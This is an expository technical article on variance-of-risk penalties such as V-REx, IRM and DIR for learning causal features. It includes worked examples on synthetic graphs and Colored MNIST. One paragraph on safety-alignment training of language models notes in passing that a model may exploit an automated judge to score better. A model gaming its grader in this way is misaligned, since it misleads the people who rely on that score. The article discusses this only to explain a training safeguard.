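# Penalising the variance of risk across interventions to learn causal features

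## Environments, interventions and spurious features

Risk-variance penalties are a family of training methods in machine learning. Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss over all of its data. A risk-variance penalty also pushes the loss to be the same in each of several environments, which differ in parts of the input that should not matter for the answer. This is meant to make the model drop coincidental patterns and keep the features that cause the label, so that it still works when the data change. The best-known versions are V-REx (variance risk extrapolation), from 2020, which needs data already divided into environments, and DIR (discovering invariant rationales), from 2022, which creates its own environments by swapping parts of the input.

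*Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with small artificial graphs of nodes and edges. Each graph consists of a motif (a house, a cycle or a crane) attached to a base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel), and the task is to name the motif. In the training data, 90% of the houses sit on trees, 5% on ladders and 5% on wheels. Suppose that 90% of cycles likewise sit on ladders and 90% of cranes on wheels, and that all three motifs are equally common. A model can then get 90% of the graphs right by looking only at the base. If motifs are then attached to bases at random, the same model gets a third of the graphs right, no better than guessing.

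### The terms, applied to the graphs

The motif is the *causal part* of the input, $C$, which alone determines the label $Y$. The base is the *non-causal part*, $S$, the rest of the input. Wu and colleagues expect the same division in real data. In a sentence with a sentiment label, $C$ could be the positive or negative words and $S$ the prepositions and linking words; in a molecule, $C$ could be the functional groups and $S$ the carbon structure. Their models first select a subgraph, called the *rationale*, and then predict the label from it. If the motif is a house and the base is a tree, a sound rationale is the house, but a model that relies on the shortcut selects pieces of the tree.

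An *environment*, which many papers call a domain, is one data distribution among several that share the mechanism producing the label. A collection of graphs in which 90% of the motifs sit on their favourite base is one environment, and a collection with 70% is another. In both, a house motif means the label "house". The *risk* of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there,

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

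where $P_e$ is the environment's distribution and $\ell$ is the loss function. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer 0, the model that reads the base has a risk of 0.1 in the 90% collection and 0.3 in the 70% collection. A model that reads the motif has a risk of 0 in both. The *risk variance* is the variance of these numbers over the environments, here 0.01 for the base reader and 0 for the motif reader. The base is a *spurious feature*, meaning that its association with the label changes from one environment to another.

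The standard training method, *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), pools the data from all environments and minimises the average loss. On these graphs, ERM would in principle still learn to use the motif, since it predicts the label without error, but the base may be easier to learn and already gives 90% accuracy. Pooling also discards useful information. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the NIST collection of handwritten digits, which came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of the MNIST dataset shuffled these digits so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers, but this destroyed the information about which patterns hold for every writer.

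### Conditioning and intervening

A *structural causal model* (SCM) is a set of equations giving each variable as a function of its direct causes and independent noise. For the graphs, noise determines the motif $C$, the motif and further noise determine the base $S$, and the motif alone determines the label, $Y = f_Y(C)$. The base has no effect on the label, but the two correlate because the motif affects both, through what is called a backdoor path, $S \leftarrow C \rightarrow Y$. For example, a tree base is evidence of a house motif, which determines the label. A common cause of motif and base, such as the habits of whoever assembled the data, would have a similar effect. If motif and base were independent, the base would carry no information about the label.

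Restricting the data to graphs with a tree does not remove the correlation. It leaves a sample that is 90% houses, 5% cycles and 5% cranes. In symbols, conditioning on $S=s$ gives

$$P(Y=y \mid S=s) = \sum_c P(Y=y \mid C=c)\,P(C=c \mid S=s).$$

A *do-intervention*, written $do(S=s)$, sets $S$ to the value $s$ and cuts its dependence on its causes. Here that means taking every graph in the collection, cycles and cranes included, and moving its motif onto a tree. The tree no longer carries any information about the motif, and so

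$$P(Y=y \mid do(S=s)) = \sum_c P(Y=y \mid C=c)\,P(C=c).$$

Only the last factor differs. For the label "house" and the base "tree", conditioning gives a probability of 0.9 and intervening gives one third, which is the share of houses in the whole collection.

Each value of $s$ produces its own interventional distribution, and these distributions can serve as environments. The *interventional variance* is the variance of the risk across them. The base reader is wrong on two thirds of the graphs whether the base is a tree, a ladder or a wheel, so its interventional variance is zero even though its average risk is high. Penalising variance alone would therefore not rule it out, which is one reason to penalise both variance and average risk.

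### What survives an intervention

These methods rest on the fact that if one predicts $Y$ from all of its direct causes, the relation stays the same whatever happens to the other variables, as long as nobody changes the equation for $Y$. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces this observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943 and calls the proof trivial. The distribution of $Y$ given its causes depends only on the function $f_Y$ and the noise in $Y$, and neither changes with the environment. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, point out that the relation may shift if one leaves out a direct cause or replaces it with an indirect one.

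The converse inference, from invariance to causes, is much less reliable. With a single environment, there is nothing to compare, so invariance rules out no set of features. More environments and stronger interventions leave fewer candidate sets. Bühlmann judges that determining the causes typically requires either very many environments or special assumptions, for example about nonlinearity or the noise distribution. *Identification* means that, given unlimited data, the causal predictor is the only solution of the stated objective.

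### Causal, invariant and worst-case-optimal predictors

On the house-and-tree graphs, a model that predicts from the motif uses the cause of the label, relies on a relation that never changes, and does no worse when the base changes. In other problems, a predictor can have some of these properties without the others, so separate names are useful. The *causal predictor*, also written $f_Y$, is the best predictor of the label from its direct causes alone. An *invariant predictor* uses features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. A *worst-case-optimal predictor* has the lowest possible maximum risk, $\max_e R_e(f)$, over some set of environments that might occur after training.

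Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which $Y$ has one cause, $X_1$, and one effect, $X_2$:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. A regression on both features gives $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. ERM on an equal mix of the two gives $X_2$ a weight of about 0.94 and has a mean squared error a little below 1, whereas the causal rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ has errors of 10 and 20. Even with unlimited data, ERM would still rely on the effect $X_2$, because doing so gives a lower error on the training distribution.

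Predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ fails badly if somebody sets $X_2$ to a million, which Arjovsky and colleagues include as a possible environment. They allow any change to the equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$, and any noise level in $Y$ up to some maximum. Over this very large set, $\hat{Y} = X_1$ is the only linear rule with a finite worst-case risk, and it is causal, invariant and worst-case optimal.

Other results of this kind also depend on a rich set of environments. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove that the best predictor from an invariant set of features is worst-case optimal when the test distribution can be essentially anything that preserves the relation between those features and the label. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, assume that $Y$ causes none of the covariates and that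 its noise is additive. They show that the causal predictor is the unique optimum if the environments include do-interventions that set all covariates at once to any values. This holds because wherever another predictor disagrees with $f_Y$, some intervention sets the covariates to that point.

With a smaller set of environments, the causal predictor differs from the other two. If the equations stay the same, the noise in $Y$ stays at variance 1, and only the distribution of $X_1$ varies, the best regression on both features is $(X_1+X_2)/2$ in every environment. This predictor is invariant and worst-case optimal over these environments, with a mean squared error of 0.5, against 1 for the causal rule. It is useless for deciding how to change $Y$, though, because raising $X_2$ directly has no effect on $Y$. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) make this distinction explicitly in *Out-of-Distribution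 Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, which introduced V-REx. Their goal is generalisation, not causal inference, and they note that invariant prediction can sometimes use non-causal relationships, while deciding which interventions to perform requires a causal model.

The causal predictor can also fall short in the worst case when something unobserved influences both the features and the label. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, write the label as $Y = f_Y(X) + \xi$, where $\xi$ has mean zero and may correlate with $X$ through the hidden variable. Under an intervention $i$, the mean squared error of any predictor $g$ is

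$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[(f_Y(X)-g(X))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}[\xi^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[\xi\,(f_Y(X)-g(X))\big].$$

The causal predictor's error is $\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]$ under every intervention. Another predictor can have a lower error only through the last term, by using $X$ to predict $\xi$. If even one intervention in the set removes the dependence between $X$ and the hidden variable, the last term vanishes under that intervention, and no predictor has a lower worst-case risk than the causal one. If none does, a non-causal predictor may have a lower worst-case risk. Christiansen and colleagues prove that the mean squared distance between such a predictor and the causal one is at most four times the variance of $\xi$. The gain also depends on knowing the interventions in advance, because a predictor that is optimal for one set of interventions can do worse than the causal predictor under interventions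 outside it.

Using all the invariant information does not guarantee the lowest worst-case risk either. In *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) construct a counterexample with three binary variables: the label, an effect of the label whose mechanism changes between environments, and a third variable that depends on both. They build a stable predictor from the third variable by computing its relation to the label under a do-intervention on the changeable effect. For some choices of the probabilities, this predictor has a higher worst-case risk than one that always gives the same answer. The usual optimality proofs are for ordinary conditional distributions and generally do not carry over when the "do" cannot be removed from the formula.

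### From matching residuals to matching risks

The main methods differ in what they require to stay constant across environments. Peters and colleagues' invariant causal prediction searches through subsets of the features. Its faster version fits one regression per subset to the pooled data and tests whether the residuals (the leftover errors) have the same mean and variance in every environment. The method keeps only the features common to all the subsets that pass, which limits the chance of naming a false cause, but the search takes a great deal of computation when there are many features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), introduced by Arjovsky and colleagues in 2019, was meant for inputs such as images, where single pixels make poor causal variables. It looks for a representation of the input on which one classifier is optimal in every environment. In 2020, V-REx and Xie and colleagues'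 *Risk Variance Penalization* required only that the risks match, and penalised their variance. This is simpler, but not always a weaker condition. In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, the causal rule meets IRM's condition but has risks of 10 and 20, while the pooled ERM rule has almost the same risk in both environments. Invariant causal prediction has the same difficulty there, because the residual variance changes. All of these methods need the environments to be given in advance. DIR removed that requirement in 2022 by splitting each graph into a presumed causal part and a remainder, then exchanging the remainders between graphs to imitate $do(S=s)$. Research continues on the connection to worst-case risk. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) proves, for a different penalty, that the penalised risk equals a worst-case risk over reweighted versions of the training distribution,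 minus a term that grows with the size of the reweighting.

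## The variance penalty and its gradient

V-REx adds one term to ordinary training. With $m$ training environments, and $\bar R(f)$ for the average of the risks $R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)$, the penalised objective is

$$J_\lambda(f) = \bar R(f) + \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\big(R_e(f)-\bar R(f)\big)^2 .$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives ERM with equal weight on each environment, and a larger $\lambda$ penalises differences between the risks more heavily. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al.) uses a sum of risks where most later papers use a mean, and calls the penalty weight $\beta$. Dividing its objective by the number of environments, $m$, leaves the minimiser unchanged and gives $\lambda=\beta/m$, so with two environments $\beta=80$ means $\lambda=40$. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (Lai and Wang, 2024) extends the objective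 to any probability distribution over environments, so the environments can have unequal weights or form a continuum, such as all the values an intervention might give a variable.

### The Colored MNIST example

The standard test case for these methods is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced together with IRM. The task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5, but a random 25% of the images carry the wrong label. Each digit is red or green. The colour agrees with the label for 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. The causal part is the shape of the digit, and colour is the spurious feature. The error rates of three simple predictors are:

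| Predictor | 80% environment | 90% environment | Mean | Variance | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.90 |
| Shape | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Constant guess | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

ERM prefers colour. Under the penalised objective colour costs $0.15+0.0025\lambda$ and shape costs 0.25, so if these two are the only options, shape wins once $\lambda$ exceeds 40. Only the mean term separates the constant guess from shape. (Actual training uses a smooth loss such as cross-entropy instead of the error rate, so the threshold of 40 does not carry over to real runs.)

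### Worst-case training with negative weights

Krueger and colleagues arrived at the variance penalty through robust optimisation, which minimises the worst risk over a set of possible environments. The usual version for data with several environments is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the highest risk among the training environments. This also protects against every mixture of those environments, because the risk in a mixture is a weighted average of the separate risks. On Colored MNIST, however, group DRO selects colour, whose highest training error is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for shape. Colour agrees with the label between 80% and 90% of the time in any mixture of the two environments, so it is the better feature in all of them.

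Minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx) enlarges the set by allowing negative weights. The weights $q_e$ still add up to 1, but each can go as low as $-\alpha$:

$$\max_{\sum_e q_e=1,\;q_e\ge-\alpha}\;\sum_{e=1}^m q_e R_e(f) \;=\; (1+m\alpha)\max_e R_e(f)\;-\;\alpha\sum_{e=1}^m R_e(f).$$

The right-hand side follows because the weighted sum is largest when every environment except the worst has the lowest permitted weight, which leaves $1+(m-1)\alpha$ for the worst. With $\alpha=0$, this is group DRO again.

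A negative weight extends the difference between the training environments beyond what the data contain. Weights of 1.5 on the 80% environment and −0.5 on the 90% environment describe an environment in which colour agrees with the label $1.5\times 80\%-0.5\times 90\%=75\%$ of the time. Colour and shape predict the label equally well there, so MM-REx favours shape for any $\alpha$ above 0.5. Weights of 8 and −7 give 10% agreement, as in the test environment. Beyond 9 and −8 the agreement would be negative, so the weights no longer describe any possible data, although the objective is still well defined.

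One can also write the MM-REx objective as the highest risk plus $\alpha$ times the sum of each environment's shortfall from it. If the largest difference between two risks is $\varepsilon$, the objective is at least $\alpha\varepsilon$ above the highest risk. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only predictors with exactly equal risks keep a finite cost, and V-REx has the same limit as $\lambda$ grows. The identification theorems for these methods concern this limit. With only two environments, the two objectives are

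$$\bar R+\big(\alpha+\tfrac12\big)\,|R_1-R_2| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar R+\tfrac{\lambda}{4}\,(R_1-R_2)^2,$$

so MM-REx penalises the absolute gap and V-REx penalises its square. Krueger and colleagues found the variance version simpler, more stable and more effective, and suspect that its smoother gradient is the reason. When the two risks cross, MM-REx abruptly swaps the weights $1+\alpha$ and $-\alpha$, while under V-REx the weights change gradually.

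The step from MM-REx to the variance was a practical substitution, and Xie and colleagues, in *Risk Variance Penalization*, supplied a derivation for something close to it. Instead of bounding each weight separately, they bound the total distance from equal weights, requiring $\sum_e (q_e-1/m)^2\le\rho/m^2$, and allow negative weights. Since the deviations $q_e-1/m$ add up to zero, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

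$$\sum_e q_eR_e \;=\; \bar R+\sum_e\Big(q_e-\frac1m\Big)\big(R_e-\bar R\big)\;\le\;\bar R+\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{m}}\;\mathrm{sd}(R_1,\dots,R_m).$$

Some choice of weights reaches this bound if the weights can go low enough. The worst case therefore depends on the standard deviation of the risks, not their variance, and Xie and colleagues penalise the standard deviation in their method, risk variance penalisation (RVP). The penalty weight, $\sqrt{\rho/m}$, is the size of the shift that RVP protects the model against. On Colored MNIST, the colour model's risks have a standard deviation of 0.05, so the shape model has the lower penalised risk once the penalty weight exceeds 2. This threshold corresponds to the same 75% environment as before.

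Xie and colleagues describe RVP as equivalent to MM-REx, which is exactly right with two environments. With more than two, each predictor has some $\rho$ at which the two objectives agree, but that $\rho$ can differ between predictors, so the two methods may choose different models.

### Raising the loss where the model does best

Training follows the gradient of the objective with respect to the model's parameters. The derivative of the variance is $\frac{2}{m}\sum_e(R_e-\bar R)(\nabla R_e-\nabla\bar R)$, and the part with $\nabla\bar R$ drops out because the deviations $R_e-\bar R$ add up to zero. This leaves

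$$\nabla J_\lambda=\sum_{e=1}^m \frac1m\Big[1+2\lambda\big(R_e-\bar R\big)\Big]\nabla R_e .$$

V-REx is therefore ordinary training with continually recalculated weights on the environments. An environment with above-average risk gets more weight. If an environment's risk is more than $1/(2\lambda)$ below average, its weight is negative, and training pushes the loss there up. Qiao and Low (2024) carry out this derivation in *Understanding Domain Generalization* and call the upward push "unlearning". They report that the better-performing models tend to use a $\lambda$ above 100.

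For the colour model, the weights are $0.5+0.05\lambda$ on the 80% environment and $0.5-0.05\lambda$ on the 90% environment, so the second is negative when $\lambda$ exceeds 10. At $\lambda=40$ the weights are 2.5 and −1.5. Because they sum to 1, the gradient step is the same as an ERM step in an extrapolated environment where colour agrees with the label only 65% of the time. Shape is the better feature in that environment. If a feature lowers the loss equally in every environment, the gradient towards using it is the same as under ERM for any $\lambda$.

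Raising the loss is intentional. Switching from colour to shape raises the error in the two training environments from 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.25, and no method that requires better training performance would make that switch. The same mechanism does harm when the better performance in one environment was legitimate, because worsening it reduces the variance just as well as improving performance in the other environment.

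Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, encountered this problem when training language models to respond consistently to the same request in different wordings. Answers to some wordings, such as multiple-choice questions, can be checked automatically. Open-ended wordings need a less reliable training signal, such as another model acting as judge. A model usually does better on the checkable version, so the variance penalty pushes its performance there down towards its performance on the open-ended ones. To prevent this, they treat the checkable version as a fixed anchor and penalise the squared distance of each open-ended risk from the anchor's risk. The training procedure holds the anchor's risk constant when it computes the gradient, so the penalty no longer pushes the anchor's loss up. If an open-ended version scores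 better than the anchor, the penalty still pushes its score down, because the model may be exploiting the judge. Across tasks in safety, moral reasoning and mathematics, they report gains of 12.71% in accuracy over groups of related prompts and 33.49% in consistency on unfamiliar ones.

This remedy requires knowing which environment to trust. With the 90% environment as the anchor in Colored MNIST, both environments would keep positive weights, and colour remains the better feature under any positive weights.

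### What a finite penalty leaves behind

The threshold of 40 assumed a choice between colour and shape, but a network can also use some of each. Consider a predictor that follows colour for a random fraction $p$ of the images and shape for the rest. Its mean error is $0.25-0.10p$ and its risk variance is $0.0025p^2$, so the penalised objective is

$$0.25-0.10\,p+0.0025\,\lambda p^2 .$$

For $\lambda$ up to 20, the best predictor uses colour alone. Above 20, it follows colour a fraction $p=20/\lambda$ of the time and shape otherwise. At $\lambda=40$, colour alone and shape alone have the same penalised risk, and the predictor that follows each half the time does better than both, with an error of 0.575 in the test environment. The test error falls to 0.38 at $\lambda=100$ and about 0.26 at $\lambda=1000$, but the reliance on colour never reaches zero. A small enough reliance on colour always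 lowers the penalised risk, because the benefit grows in proportion to $p$ and the penalty only in proportion to $p^2$. Penalising the standard deviation instead makes both terms proportional to $p$, so the best predictor switches from colour alone to shape alone at a penalty weight of 2.

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, find the same pattern in a more general analysis. Using a technique from the physics of phase transitions, they expand the objective around the point where the model does not use the shortcut and examine the lowest-order terms. In their basic model, a feature's influence is the product of two trainable weights. The benefit of a shortcut is therefore second order in the weights, while the V-REx penalty is fourth order and so has almost no effect when the weights are near zero. They conclude that V-REx shrinks a shortcut gradually and leaves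 some of it at any finite $\lambda$. Some other penalties, including one that matches the average features across environments, have a second-order part and can remove a shortcut completely at a finite strength. Experiments with their basic model and with small neural networks showed the same difference.

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) explains why trying many values of $\lambda$ can fail to find the right compromise between the average loss and the invariance penalty. It treats the two as separate goals and considers the Pareto front, the set of models for which neither goal can improve without harm to the other. Minimising a fixed weighted sum of the goals cannot reach the parts of the front that are not convex. For example, suppose a third Colored MNIST model had a mean error of 0.22 and a variance of 0.0012. Neither the colour model nor the shape model beats it on both counts,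 yet for every $\lambda$ one of them has a lower penalised objective. This problem matters more for V-REx when the desired predictor's risks differ slightly than when they are exactly equal, because a large enough $\lambda$ favours a predictor with equal risks over any model with unequal risks.

### Memorised training data

So far the risks have been exact expected losses, but in practice the penalty uses training losses. A large neural network can fit all the training data, including wrong labels. Its training loss is then close to zero in every environment, so the variance is too, whichever features the network uses. With two environments and a non-negative loss, the variance cannot exceed the square of the mean loss. At a mean loss of 0.01 and $\lambda=40$, the penalty is therefore at most 0.004.

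Krueger and colleagues found that training with plain ERM for long enough on Colored MNIST brought both the V-REx and IRM penalties close to zero, although neither was part of the training loss. Colour predicts the label correctly for 85% of the training images on average and shape for 75%, so a training accuracy well above 85% is a sign of memorisation. By that stage the penalty is nearly the same for a model that uses colour as for one that uses shape.

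Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove a related result for the practical version of IRM, which penalises the squared gradient of each environment's risk with respect to a scaling factor on the model's output. If the total training loss is at most $\delta$, this penalty is at most a constant times $\delta$. A low training loss therefore guarantees a small penalty, even if the model relies on spurious features. Such a model can reach a low loss most easily when the environments are similar or the network is very large. To address this, they apply the ideas behind MM-REx and V-REx to the IRM penalty instead of the risks. One version magnifies the penalty of the worst environment, and the other adds the variance of the penalties. They report better accuracy than earlier variants of IRM on several image datasets. A network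 that fits every example perfectly would still make the new penalties vanish, because they too depend on the gradient of the loss on the training examples.

Whether a network gets that far depends partly on the penalty itself. Qiao and Low first show why wrong labels make shortcuts more attractive under ERM. They compare two linear classifiers that both fit all $n$ training examples. One uses the invariant features and memorises the examples with wrong labels. The other uses the spurious features and memorises every example in which these disagree with the given label. Each memorised example increases the size of the classifier's weights, and gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights. If the spurious feature agrees with the true label in a fraction $\gamma$ of cases and a fraction $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, the invariant classifier has

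$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

fewer examples to memorise. With 1,000 examples and $\gamma=0.99$, this advantage is 10 examples if all labels are right and only 5 if a quarter are wrong. The spurious feature is often simpler and needs smaller weights to begin with, so a reduced advantage can tip the balance. In simulations with these values of $n$ and $\gamma$, ERM was almost perfect on the examples that contradicted the shortcut as long as the labels were clean, and got steadily worse as Qiao and Low added noise. More data reduced the errors.

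V-REx partly resists memorisation. Qiao and Low hypothesise that memorising an example lowers the loss only in that example's own environment. If that environment's loss falls far enough below average, its weight becomes negative and later steps undo the memorisation. To test this, they trained models on Colored MNIST with 25% wrong labels for 20,000 steps, four times the usual length. ERM and group DRO memorised the wrong labels, while V-REx and IRM with strong penalties largely did not, even though complete memorisation would have given zero loss and zero variance. This is compatible with Krueger and colleagues' observation, because their network memorised the data without any penalty in its loss. A penalty can apparently prevent memorisation but does little to reverse it once it is complete. The resistance did not lead to consistent gains over ERM on real photographs. Qiao and Low suggest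 that networks already trained on other images need fewer steps and so memorise less under any method.

### Sampling noise

Even without memorisation, two environments with equal risks will have somewhat different losses in any finite sample. Suppose that the loss on a single example has variance $\sigma_e^2$ in environment $e$ and that the sample from that environment has $n_e$ examples. The measured risk then has a sampling variance of $\sigma_e^2/n_e$, and with independent samples the expected value of the measured risk variance is

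$$\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m)+\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^m\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_e}.$$

The factor $1-1/m$ appears because subtracting the average $\bar R$ removes part of the noise. For the shape model, with an error rate of 0.25, the loss variance is $0.25\times0.75=0.1875$. With two environments and 64 examples from each, the noise term is about 0.0015, compared with a true variance of 0.0025 for the colour model. The colour model's noise term is about 0.0010, so on average the measured difference in variance between the two models shrinks to 0.0020, and the threshold for preferring shape rises from 40 to about 50.

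Sampling noise affects individual steps more than the averages. On batches of this size, the gap between the shape model's two measured error rates has a standard deviation of about 0.08. At $\lambda=40$, a gap of that size gives weights of about 2 and −1, although the true risks are equal and both weights should be 0.5. The environment that happened to have the easier examples gets the negative weight.

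The noise also favours predictors whose loss is more uniform across examples, because their noise term is smaller. Under cross-entropy, a model that gives every label a probability of one half has the same loss on every example and therefore no noise term, so a large $\lambda$ with small batches adds to the pull towards a constant guess. The noise term shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size, and with 25,000 examples per environment it would be about 0.000004 for the shape model. In the experiments of Wang, He and Cui, invariance penalties began to damage the stable features at lower strengths with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192, which fits this explanation.

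Similar environments make the problem worse. If a spurious feature's error rate differs by 0.02 between two environments, the true risk variance is 0.0001, a fifteenth of the noise in the example above. Qiao and Low built pairs of environments from photographs of birds and of faces. Within each pair, the strength of the spurious correlation differed by less than two percentage points, and they give this as one possible reason V-REx and IRM had no clear advantage there.

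### Starting point and timing

The outcome of training with the penalty also depends heavily on what the network has learned before the penalty takes effect. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022) tested nine methods for generalising to new environments, including V-REx, on Colored MNIST, with 0 to 250 epochs (passes through the data) of preliminary ERM training and five penalty weights. All nine methods failed from a random start, even with the stopping point chosen by test performance. V-REx reached an accuracy of 53.1% from a random start and 69.3% after ERM training. For some methods, too much preliminary training lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

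The worked example suggests why a strong penalty is harmful early in training. Colour is easier to learn than shape, but once $\lambda$ exceeds 140, a network that has learned only colour has a higher penalised objective than one that makes a constant guess. In principle, the network should still be pushed towards shape, since shape helps equally in both environments. But the two environments contain different images, so learning shape also changes their measured losses unequally for a while, and a large $\lambda$ penalises this difference heavily.

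Krueger and colleagues likewise found that a strong early penalty pushed the network towards a constant prediction and impeded further learning. They got the best results by raising the penalty weight sharply after about 100 epochs, when the network had learned useful features but had not yet begun to memorise the training images. For other problems, they propose raising the weight when the gap between training and validation accuracy starts to grow, which requires no test data. They derived this rule from their Colored MNIST runs, however, and say it needs testing on other tasks.

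Waiting does not help if the preliminary training never finds the right features. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) analyses a small image network trained with ERM and then with the IRM penalty, and concludes that the network can hardly learn during the second stage what it learned poorly in the first. It proposes extending the first stage by training on subsets of the data that require new features, while retaining the features already learned. Zhang and colleagues similarly train a model, divide the data into the examples it gets right and those it gets wrong, and train another model to do well on both groups, which forces it to find different features. After several rounds, they train a single network to reproduce the outputs of all these models. Starting from that network, V-REx reached 70.3%, close to the 72.1% of a network trained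 on shape alone.

Zhang and colleagues also started six methods from a network that had learned only shape, using the largest penalty weight in their search, but test accuracy still fell as training moved the networks back towards colour. They suggest that the penalties either have unwanted solutions or are too weak. For V-REx, the fraction $p=20/\lambda$ explains the direction of the drift, because a pure shape model is never quite the minimum at a finite $\lambda$. It predicts only a small drift when $\lambda$ is large, so a large drift would need another cause, such as memorisation.

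## How interventions on part of an input are produced

DIR creates its environments by exchanging the non-causal parts of graphs, so it first has to find those parts. The labels do not show which edges belong to the motif, so the model has to learn where to split each graph while learning to classify it.

### Selecting the rationale

The first component of DIR is a graph neural network (GNN), which computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining information from neighbouring nodes. An edge between nodes with vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ gets the score $\sigma(z_i^\top z_j)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The fraction $r$ of edges with the highest scores becomes the rationale, which is the model's current estimate of $C$, and the remaining edges become its complement, the current estimate of $S$.

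Wu and colleagues set $r$ by hand because searching for the smallest sufficient rationale could take exponential time. They use 25% for the motif graphs, 60% for sentences, and 80% for molecules and for graphs made from images of digits. In the motif data, 25% is about 9 of the 35 edges in an average training graph and 33 of the 131 in an average test graph, even though the test graphs are larger because of their bases.

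A hard cut-off gives training no useful gradient. The version of DIR in GOOD, a software library for testing graph models under distribution shift, deals with this by also using the scores as weights. The higher a selected edge's score, the more information the next network passes along it, so training can adjust that score. An edge outside the rationale gets no direct gradient, and its score changes only because the same network produces all the scores.

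### The joint prediction and the objective

A second GNN encodes the rationale and the complement separately. One classifier turns the rationale's encoding into logits $a$ (one unnormalised score per class), and another turns the complement's encoding into logits $b$. To imitate $do(S=s_i)$, DIR pairs the complement of graph $i$ with the rationale of every graph $j$ in turn, and computes the joint logits

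$$a_j\odot\sigma(b_i),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies class by class. The pair keeps the label $y_j$ of the graph that supplied the rationale. For a batch of $B$ graphs, the interventional risks and the penalised objective are

$$R_i=\frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}\ell\big(a_j\odot\sigma(b_i),\,y_j\big),\qquad J_\lambda=\bar R+\lambda\cdot\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big(R_i-\bar R\big)^2 .$$

This is the V-REx objective with complements in place of environments. Wu and colleagues describe a memory bank that holds the complements of all training graphs, but their batch algorithm takes the complements from the current batch.

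A separate loss trains the complement classifier to predict the label from the complement alone, so that $b$ captures any shortcut in the complement. This loss updates only that classifier, not the encoder or the edge scores. The algorithm also blocks the gradient of $J_\lambda$ at $\sigma(b_i)$, so $J_\lambda$ trains the edge scorer, the encoder and the rationale classifier, but not the complement classifier. Without this block, training could lower the variance by making the complement classifier give the same output for every graph.

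At test time, DIR drops the complement branch and predicts from $a$ alone.

### One batch of three graphs

Consider a batch with a house on a tree, a house on a wheel and a cycle on a ladder. Suppose that the model has selected the motif in each case, and that the rationale logits are 3 for the right class and 0 for the other two. The complement classifier has learned the shortcut, so its logits are 2 for the motif that usually sits on the given base (house for tree, crane for wheel, cycle for ladder) and −2 for the others. Since $\sigma(2)=0.88$ and $\sigma(-2)=0.12$, a tree leaves the house logit at 2.64, whereas a wheel or a ladder reduces it to 0.36. The cross-entropy losses are as follows, with the original pairs in bold:

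| Rationale and label | Tree, from graph 1 | Wheel, from graph 2 | Ladder, from graph 3 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph 1, house | **0.133** | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.628 |
| Graph 2, house | 0.133 | **0.875** | 0.875 | 0.628 |
| Graph 3, cycle | 0.875 | 0.875 | **0.133** | 0.628 |
| Column average = interventional risk | 0.380 | 0.875 | 0.628 | 0.628 |

The column averages are the interventional risks, because each column fixes the complement and includes every rationale. Their mean is 0.628 and their variance is 0.041. The row averages show how hard each graph is across complements. Their variance is zero here, and DIR does not use it.

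The penalty weight $\lambda$ determines how much the variance matters. Wu and colleagues report $\lambda=0.01$ for the motif graphs, 0.0001 for the digit graphs, 0.001 for the molecules and 100 for the sentences. With a constant $\lambda$ of 0.01, the penalty in this batch would be 0.0004, compared with a mean risk of 0.628. Training would then almost entirely reduce the mean risk, which requires the model to predict correctly with foreign complements.

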